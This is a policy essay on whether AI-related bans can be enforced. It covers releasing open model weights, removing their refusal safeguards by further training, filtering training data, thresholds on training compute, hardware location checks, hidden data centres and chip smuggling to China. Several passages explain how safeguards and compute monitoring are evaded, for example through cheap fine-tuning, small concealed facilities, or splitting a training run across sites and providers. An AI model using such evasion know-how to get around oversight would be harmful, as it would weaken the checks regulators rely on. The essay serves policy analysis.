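Signed photographs also have limits. Someone can point a signing camera at a fake on a screen, and the signature will be valid because the camera did take the picture. Most existing photographs have no signature, and a witness to police violence may not want a file that could reveal who filmed it. If viewers came to distrust everything unsigned, such witnesses would be among the first to lose credibility. Signing therefore seems most useful for organisations that publish under their own name, such as broadcasters and election offices, because people can then check that a statement came from them.

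## Are open-weight models permitted because a ban could not be enforced?

Governments can act against a company that sells a nudification app, but they cannot easily stop someone from running an open image model at home. Language models with published weights raise the same problem. But governments have rarely given the difficulty of enforcement as their main reason for letting developers publish weights. They have more often cited innovation, competition with China and a lack of evidence that open models make serious harm much more likely.

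### What releasing the weights does

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, people use the model by sending requests to the developer's servers. The developer can refuse some requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It gives up these powers when it publishes the weights.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, explains in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that people can alter a published model and run it on their own machines without sharing data with its developer. A hospital may want this privacy so that patient records never have to leave its computers, but the same privacy protects someone who uses the model to write malware.

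A developer cannot take back weights it has released. A site that hosts them can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a network in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file, so there was no central copy to delete. A developer that later discovers a model is dangerous can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

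Safeguards on open-weight models are also easy to remove. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with further training. In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI, the chairs of two US House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a powerful new Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). People can trick closed models into answering forbidden questions too, but the developer can fix the weakness for every user at once.

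### Five rules that people might call a ban

A government could forbid people to publish, host, download or use model weights. It could also refuse to buy products that contain them. These rules differ greatly in who could check compliance.

| What the rule forbids | Who could check | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | A regulator that follows known developers | Leaks, anonymous uploads and foreign releases |
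| Hosting copies | Sites where people share models | Altered copies and file-sharing networks |
| Downloading | Hosting sites, for their own downloads | Copies that people pass on privately |
| Using a model | Employers, auditors and investigators | Use on a private computer |
| Selling the government products that contain it | Purchasing agencies and their contractors | Models that a supplier hides or renames |

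Publishing is the easiest to check because developers want people to know about their models. In late October 2026, Mistral published the weights of Large 4, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, pitched as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A regulator would have learned of either release from the company's publicity.

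The regulator would still have to decide which models the ban covered, and size is a poor guide to capability. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat a 70-billion-parameter model from the previous generation on several tests.

A ban on hosting would depend on sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models. These sites can find exact copies by comparing files, but a copy with even one changed weight no longer matches. A closer comparison can often link an altered model to its source, because further training usually changes the weights only slightly. That takes more work, and the checker must have the file.

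Downloads are harder to police. A site may log the internet address used for each download, but an address doesn't reliably identify a person, and the site has no record of copies people share with each other.

Whether anyone can detect a person's use of a model depends partly on the model's size. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Large 4 are about a terabyte, so most people would have to rent servers to run it. NTIA expected large models to depend more on commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more likely to work. By contrast, it noted that people make AI-generated child abuse images and non-consensual sexual images with models of well under 10 billion parameters. Some of the most harmful uses therefore need only a home computer.

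Investigators can still learn how a large company uses AI by asking it. The House committees sent document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and received briefings on the Chinese models these companies used. The committees did not need a technical detector for this, but they had to know which companies to ask, and they found that much of the use of Chinese models across the American economy is hard to track.

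Developers face the same difficulty with their own limits. Some publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, but NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce.

### The reasons in the policy record

NTIA wrote its report because President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for advice on open models. It considered 332 public comments and compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions for now.

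NTIA's main reason for not recommending restrictions was a lack of evidence about marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. A model that explains how to make a poison adds little risk if people can find the same instructions with a search engine. NTIA also expected restrictions to slow safety research and push investment abroad.

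Enforcement mattered less to NTIA. It warned that the risks would persist if other countries allowed their developers to publish similar models, and it asked officials to consider "legal and international enforcement challenges" when deciding at what point to restrict a model. But it also wanted the government to keep the option of restricting weights, through measures such as licences, gradual release and duties on hosting sites. It would have had little reason to want this if it considered all such rules unenforceable.

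NTIA acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone has built or released a dangerous model. It therefore wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. It also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

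The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, partly exempts open models. Developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation required of other developers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. This exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The act's prohibitions, such as the one on nudification tools, also apply to open-source systems.

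EU lawmakers justified the exemption mainly by open software's contribution to research, innovation and growth. In the act's preamble, they acknowledged that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release, but gave this as a reason for developers to notify regulators early. The difficulty of enforcement therefore led them to schedule oversight earlier, while the developer still controls the weights.

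The United States came closest to controlling weights with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025. Its weight controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. They left out models whose weights are freely available to the public, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

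Data-centre operators that wanted special approval to receive advanced chips had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave those devices. But the same conditions, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), contained an "Exemption for Intentional Publication". A company could have published its weights worldwide without the licence it needed to send them to one foreign customer.

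BIS explained in the rule's preamble that it judged the benefits of open models to outweigh their risks at the time, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. American export rules have also long excluded most published technology. Neither reason depends on BIS being unable to detect publication, which would have been far easier to detect than a secret transfer of closed weights.

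The Commerce Department's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the rule lifted the planned control on closed weights. It did not affect open weights, because the rule had never covered them.

A newer American policy first exempted open models and then moved towards including them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported on 5 August, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the plan would leave open models out.

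The White House did not comment on the exemption. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* offers two guesses. One is that a safety review would achieve little if anyone could later remove a model's safeguards. The other, which the writer thought more important, is that officials wanted American companies to publish more models and compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said the administration was very interested in building up American open-source AI.

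Only about a week later, officials were reportedly preparing to cover open models once they matched the best closed ones, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026). 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of WIRED's reporting, attributes this partly to officials' fear that businesses would avoid open models if only closed ones could get government approval. Officials also worried that up to 30 days of testing would slow development.

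If officials had exempted open models because nobody could enforce a rule on them, the models' growing abilities would not have been a reason to include them. Testing before release is also more useful than Tech Brew's first guess implies, because testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them.

Publishing weights was already legal before these policies, whereas some universities had banned chatbots before allowing them at home. The main dispute over weights was whether the danger justified a new restriction.

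### Why a purchasing ban is easier to enforce

The November 2026 House report came from two Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. They began their investigation that April, according to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

Garbarino and Moolenaar compared Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove than equipment, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

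The chairs made 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

A ban on government purchases of Chinese models is easier to enforce than a general ban, which would require the government to find violators among millions of computers. Suppliers have to show that they comply, and an agency can demand the list of components, inspect the product and refuse to pay. A contractor that knowingly lies to get paid also risks a fraud case under the False Claims Act, so its own staff or a competitor may have reason to report it.

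The proposed ban in critical infrastructure would be somewhat harder to enforce. Power and water companies don't usually sell to the federal government, so it cannot withhold payment. But they are few and easy to identify, and regulators already inspect many of them.

Agencies can still miss models that a supplier does not declare, even if every entry on its list is accurate. The supplier may not know about these models if it bought part of its software from another company that used a renamed Chinese model.

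Congress has considered bills meant to deal with such copies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two that had not become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, or software built on them, with limited exceptions such as security research. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and cover models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones.

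The defence bill's definition includes fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, and distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A fine-tuned model usually has weights close to those of the original, so an inspector with both files can compare them. A distilled model may share no weights with its source, so the inspector would need records of the training data. A developer could hide the source by leaving it out of those records.

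A purchasing ban can also affect private business. Zhou suggests that companies that serve federal agencies or defence contractors may use Chinese models less in general. Keeping a separate version of a product for the government costs money. This would not affect a shop or start-up that never sells to the government.

Other proposals in Congress have been stricter or milder. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, and critics pointed out that it could cover anyone who downloaded a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such a ban would be very hard to enforce, because people can get the same file from an American server or a friend's disk. A milder bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US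 edge in open-source AI race* (2026). It would not require any checks on users.

### Safeguards that act before release

Developers can also try to make a model safer in ways that last after they lose control of it, for example by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had removed material about dangerous biology. These models knew much less about that subject than an unfiltered model and did about as well on unrelated tests.

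Filtered models also resisted further training on the missing subject for much longer than models with safeguards added at the end. This is because the usual safeguards train a model not to reveal knowledge that remains in its weights, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning. However, a filtered model can still use the missing information if a user includes it in a request or connects the model to a search engine.

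Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove specialised papers on dangerous viruses without losing much else, but hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming skills. This is a serious limit because recent concern about open models has focused on their cyber abilities.

The other method is to train a model so that later training cannot easily undo its safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights to withstand them. The safeguards survived many of the attacks tested. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that fairly small changes to an attack could defeat such defences. A safeguard that has held so far may therefore fail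 against a new attack, and the developer cannot repair the copies already in use.

Regulators can at least check these methods. Before release, a regulator could ask for records of the filtering and have independent testers try to restore the dangerous abilities. After release, it could test the published file but could not see what people had done to their own copies.

### Whether a ban has to come first

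The case for restricting a dangerous model early is that release is permanent. NTIA wrote that restrictions can be most effective only before an ability appears in an open model, since it may be impossible to remove afterwards. If a government waits for proof of harm, thousands of people may already have the model by the time the proof arrives.

Closed models give governments more room to correct mistakes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Whether or not the order was wise, the government could reverse it. It could not have withdrawn a published model in the same way, so an open release allowed by mistake cannot be undone, whereas one delayed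 by mistake can still go ahead later.

The main objection is that a ban in one country does not stop developers in another. The House report cites an unnamed American developer's finding that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. An American developer may have a commercial interest in such a warning, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also judged Zhipu's model the most capable open model so far at cyber tasks.

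The value of a national ban therefore depends on how long it would delay comparable open models. Suppose publishing a model would cause 10 units of expected harm and 6 units of benefit a month. A ban avoids a net loss of 4 units a month until a foreign developer publishes an equivalent. If the ban also causes a fixed loss of 24 units, perhaps because developers move abroad, it is worthwhile only if the delay exceeds six months.

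The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why foreign competition weakens the case for a ban without eliminating it. The delay can also be worth more than this calculation allows if software companies use it to fix weaknesses that the model would have found, preventing some of the harm.

A ban on American releases could also make American companies more dependent on foreign models. The House chairs found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the same price. The government could prevent greater dependence by also restricting the use of Chinese models, but use is much harder to check than publication.

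How much harm open models add is still uncertain. The chairs cite a case in South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case is evidence that criminals use open models in serious attacks, but it does not establish how much the model helped or whether the attacker could have succeeded with a closed model or older tools. NTIA's idea of marginal risk requires that comparison.

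A restriction on publishing seems most defensible for a model that is well ahead of every open alternative and has shown a dangerous ability in tests. If people can already download a model with the same ability, a national ban would add little safety and would mostly restrict developers who obey it. How often a model has such a lead depends partly on China. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, American restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities for longer, and the argument that such restrictions are futile would be much weaker.

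## Can limits on computing power be checked?

Many proposals for controlling AI begin with computing power, or compute, because advanced AI chips are expensive, come from very few factories, and can't be copied the way a model's weights can. Some limits on compute are easy to check when a cloud company keeps the records and cooperates, but finding chips that their owner wants to hide is much harder. The United States has eased several of its controls since 2025, but mainly for trade and industry reasons. When chips leaked to China, officials and lawmakers mostly wanted stronger checks.

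### Why compute looked enforceable

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. With these companies' cooperation, a government can count chips as they leave the factory.

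What a regulator needs to know about chips depends on the rule. To enforce an export control, it needs to know who holds the chips and where they are. For a ban on large training runs, it needs to know what the chips are running. For a compute threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, it needs to know how many operations the chips have performed.

### How ready the checks are

Ansari's taxonomy of hardware checks rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. "Near-term" means that a mechanism still needs engineering work but not a scientific advance. Six of the mechanisms can be used to answer most of the questions above.

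| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | How many chip-hours a customer used | Deployable now | Misses chips outside the cloud |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term | Customers can split work between providers |
| Workload classification | Whether the chips are training AI | Deployable now if users cooperate | Untested against disguise |
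| Power monitoring | Roughly how large a facility is | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot identify AI by itself |
| Location checks | How far away a chip could be | Near-term in software | Secure hardware needs research |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

Workload classifiers are used to detect AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic. In cooperative settings, they have reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags if large training runs are rare. Suppose 2% of the jobs on a cloud service were large training runs, and a classifier caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other jobs. Only 28% of the jobs it flagged would be large training runs.

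A false alarm does much less harm here than in a misconduct case, because the provider can ask the customer about the job and check its own records. A bigger concern is that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their training.

Power readings are less specific, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would wrongly indicate AI training. A regulator therefore cannot calculate what share of its flags would be correct.

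To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random challenge, the chip signs the challenge with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass as being near a server in Singapore, because the cities are about 2,600 kilometres apart and its reply would take at least 17 milliseconds.

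The owner can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up. A determined smuggler might instead extract the secret key and use it in a device near the server, so the hardware's security matters. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A missing reply is harder to interpret, since the chip may be in China or just switched off.

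On-chip metering would measure compute most directly. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters that track its operations. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner may be able to interfere with them through the chip's firmware. A secure meter would need its own protected circuits, but in one design these would take up less than 1% of the chip. Developing such a meter would take 18 months to four years, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and chips containing it would take another four years to become widespread.

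### What a treaty would need

A national regulator can manage with the checks that are most ready to use, because it can order a cloud company to hand over records and punish it for lying. Rival states have no such power over each other, and each has reason to distrust the other's records. Ansari concludes that a treaty would depend heavily on on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and switches that disable hardware, all of which still need research. Physical inspection is an important exception, because it would be useful to a treaty and could begin now.

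These ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and secret research may be further along. The tools don't have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protections on a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be very expensive. Protection that reveals tampering may be enough if inspectors can examine the chips afterwards.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, because they would combine six layers of evidence. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: taps that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

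Inspectors would check a declaration in two steps. They would first re-run part of a declared training job on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the result with the one the developer saved. They would then use the sensors' power readings to estimate how much work the data centre did in total. If it did 100 units of work and the declared jobs account for 70, the developer would have to explain the other 30.

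Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three layers has a 50% chance of exposing a violation and they fail independently, a violator escapes all three only one time in eight. But whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants could fail together if a state gives the prohibited work to a small, loyal team. Baker and colleagues consider the layers that rely on people the most ready to use, but are unsure how well they would work. They expect violators to be able to get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress.

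### How small a hidden data centre can be

Most of these layers work best on data centres that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, including the one by Baker and colleagues, and ask when each kind of check would stop working. They expect governments could keep monitoring known chips and tracking new ones. If every other check failed, inspectors could shut down a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Efforts to find chips that someone has already hidden are the most likely to fail.

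Satellites can reliably find facilities with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, which draw around 10 megawatts, if no one has tried to hide them. A data centre of that size usually needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

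Sales records and company documents can help, but they leave large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to a company and located the facilities that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

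Whether a hidden facility matters depends on where the limit is set. The proposed bans that give a number set the limit for a training run between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long hidden facilities of different sizes would take to reach three such limits, assuming that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's maximum at a precision common in training.

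| H100 chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ operations looks fairly easy to police, because anyone who wanted to break it within a year would need to run nearly 100,000 chips, and hiding that many would be difficult. Stricter limits are harder to police, and one of 10²⁴ would be far harder, because a facility too small for satellites to recognise could break it in a month.

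Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies might find smaller sites, but a government that tries to conceal a facility might hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried to conceal them. They also left out consumer graphics cards, legal and political obstacles, and how other states would respond after finding a violation. The response of other states may matter most, because detection does not deter violations if no penalty follows.

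### When a threshold stops tracking capability

Even a perfect count of operations would be a poor guide to danger if developers learned to produce the same abilities with less compute. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in under four years. A model with that ability could then fall below a fixed threshold of 10²⁵.

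Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a training run as large as today's largest would use only a sixteenth as much compute as the largest run two years from now. A fixed threshold can therefore burden a growing number of ordinary models and still miss dangerous ones trained with less compute.

Developers can also stay below a threshold on purpose. For example, a company could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and distil it into a smaller model below it. If legal duties begin only when a company releases a model, neither model triggers them. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. A developer can also improve a model's answers by giving it more compute each time someone uses it, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count.

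Distributed training creates a different problem by letting a developer spread a single run over many sites. The chips in a normal training run exchange data constantly, which favours one large building with very fast connections. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer. When INTELLECT-1 was trained this way, the groups combined their results only once every 38 minutes. A violator could then use ten sites of 1,000 chips each, none of which looks unusual from above.

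A developer can also split a training run between cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Each company's records would be accurate, but a regulator would have to combine them to see the whole run.

It is unclear how far distributed training can go. The distributed models that Ansari describes had up to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, and the training methods may not keep up. But if they improve, limits on the size of a single data centre will become less useful.

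Regulators could respond to efficiency gains by lowering the threshold, but as the table above shows, the rule would then cover more small facilities, which inspectors are least able to find. Testing what a finished model can do avoids this problem for models that developers disclose, but not for models trained in secret.

### The American reporting order and the Diffusion Rule

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI made developers report very large training runs. It also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast internal connections. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

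Ansari argues that the order proved such reporting feasible. This slightly overstates the case, because nobody tested whether the reports were accurate or complete when a company had reason to mislead. Because the reports weren't tested, failed checking is also a poor explanation for the revocation. Trump's replacement order presented the change as removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

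Biden's order also called for American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but Ansari still described cloud restrictions as proposals in April 2026. That November, the department began requiring data centres that use advanced American chips to investigate who owns their customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule went much further. Besides controlling closed model weights, it would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries. The Commerce Department decided in May 2025 not to enforce it, after protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The department formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026.

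The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so smuggling cannot have shown that it was unenforceable. The protests were about what would happen if the rule worked.

### Licensed sales to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. In January 2026 officials began reviewing applications individually, subject to security conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the change followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

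The US government also had a financial interest. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Huang argued publicly that giving up the Chinese market would harm American industry.

US officials approved many more AI chips for sale to China than had arrived by July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, told Congress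 in July that only a very small quantity had arrived. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why, so the halt is weak evidence about the security conditions or Chinese demand.

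Licensed sales also make smuggling harder to prove. Under a complete ban, an H200 in a Chinese data centre is evidence of a violation. Once some are there legally, an investigator has to check whether a particular chip was licensed. Universities have a similar problem when they allow AI editing but forbid AI drafting, although a chip may be easier to trace because it can have a serial number.

### What smuggling led to

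American prosecutors have brought several cases over chips that buyers passed on to China. In March 2026 they charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of NBC reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In June the Commerce Department said it had closed a possible loophole that allowed exports through third countries.

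Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang first publicly acknowledged that smugglers were taking advanced Nvidia chips to China when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he told the committee's chairman, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

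In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that no company could stop smuggling alone, and described a new Nvidia tool, Fleet Intelligence, that helps detect it. He also said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer at the centre of the hearing, was doing so. These statements about belief could be true even if many Nvidia chips ended up in China, which is why senators wanted evidence that doesn't depend on the seller's word.

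Senators of both parties called for tighter control. In his opening statement in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were also remotely using American chips in countries such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Chinese companies that can rent chips over the internet don't need to smuggle them.

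The Commerce Department had already responded to that problem with a new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. It also requires licences for most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

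Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than a tenth of the size satellites can reliably find. The rule therefore depends on customer records and ownership checks, and a Chinese company that rents through a convincing foreign front may get past both.

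The licence requirement for data centres applies when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. American export law counts awareness that such a use is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller cannot safely ignore warning signs. But prosecutors still have to show what the seller knew, which is much harder than showing where a chip is.

### Location checks in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make it easier to locate a chip. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and on-site audits.

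The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately said the company could meet them, according to Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in presenting the bill as practical, but his account fits Ansari's view that software location checks need only engineering work.

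The bill could still produce a weak check. Newsroom America lists company attestations among the permitted options, and an attestation is only the word of the company being checked. Rehman, who writes as a non-specialist, makes a sound objection to the bill's "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can return the missing chips for the day, so surprise visits would be much more useful.

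Congress had not decided on the bill by late November. It was one of three chip-security bills that negotiators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Rehman expected the final text in December.

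### Were the controls eased because they leaked?

Smuggling was a known problem before officials eased the H200 policy, so failed enforcement could have been a cause. But neither the government nor Huang gave it as a reason, and lobbying, tariff revenue and diplomacy with China explain the change well. Officials may have privately thought that a ban weakened by smuggling was not worth its cost to American companies. If that had been their main reason, however, stronger evidence of smuggling should have led them to relax the controls further.

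The opposite happened in 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Politics probably affected the timing. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Huang, who had resigned days earlier amid questions about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia has since reinstated him. The scandal cannot explain the whole trend, though, because the June change and the House committee's vote on location checks came before it.

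Governments also had more room to improve enforcement than universities did, because they could add requirements for a few chip makers and data-centre operators. A university that distrusted its detector had no comparable supplier to regulate. Export controls can also be useful even when some chips get past them. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have been mostly successful despite some diversion, because smuggling makes chips more expensive and harder to obtain in large numbers.

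Better checks might even lead governments to permit more chip exports. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how buyers use exported chips, it could replace some country-wide bans with narrower limits and let American companies sell more. Three companies that support the Chip Security Act similarly told Congress that reliable location checks would speed up export approvals. These companies develop location technology and would profit from the law, but their reasoning is plausible. Universities relaxed their bans for the opposite reason, because their checks had failed.

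## When is giving up an unenforceable ban justified?

The universities of Sydney and Bath allow AI wherever they cannot supervise students, largely because they could not check for it there. That does not justify the decision, because a rule that nobody can check may still change how people behave, and permission has drawbacks too. Legal scholars argued about such rules long before chatbots existed, and governments have faced the same choice over nuclear tests, biological weapons, tape recorders and encryption.

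### Why an unenforced rule can do harm

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thought that lawmakers have duties to the people they govern. *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) lists eight principles that Fuller considered essential to law. For example, rules must be public, clear and possible to obey, and must not apply to acts committed before they existed. Under another principle, which the philosopher David Luban calls congruence, officials must enforce the law as written. A university departs from this principle if it bans all AI use but punishes only the few students who leave a chatbot's reply in an essay.

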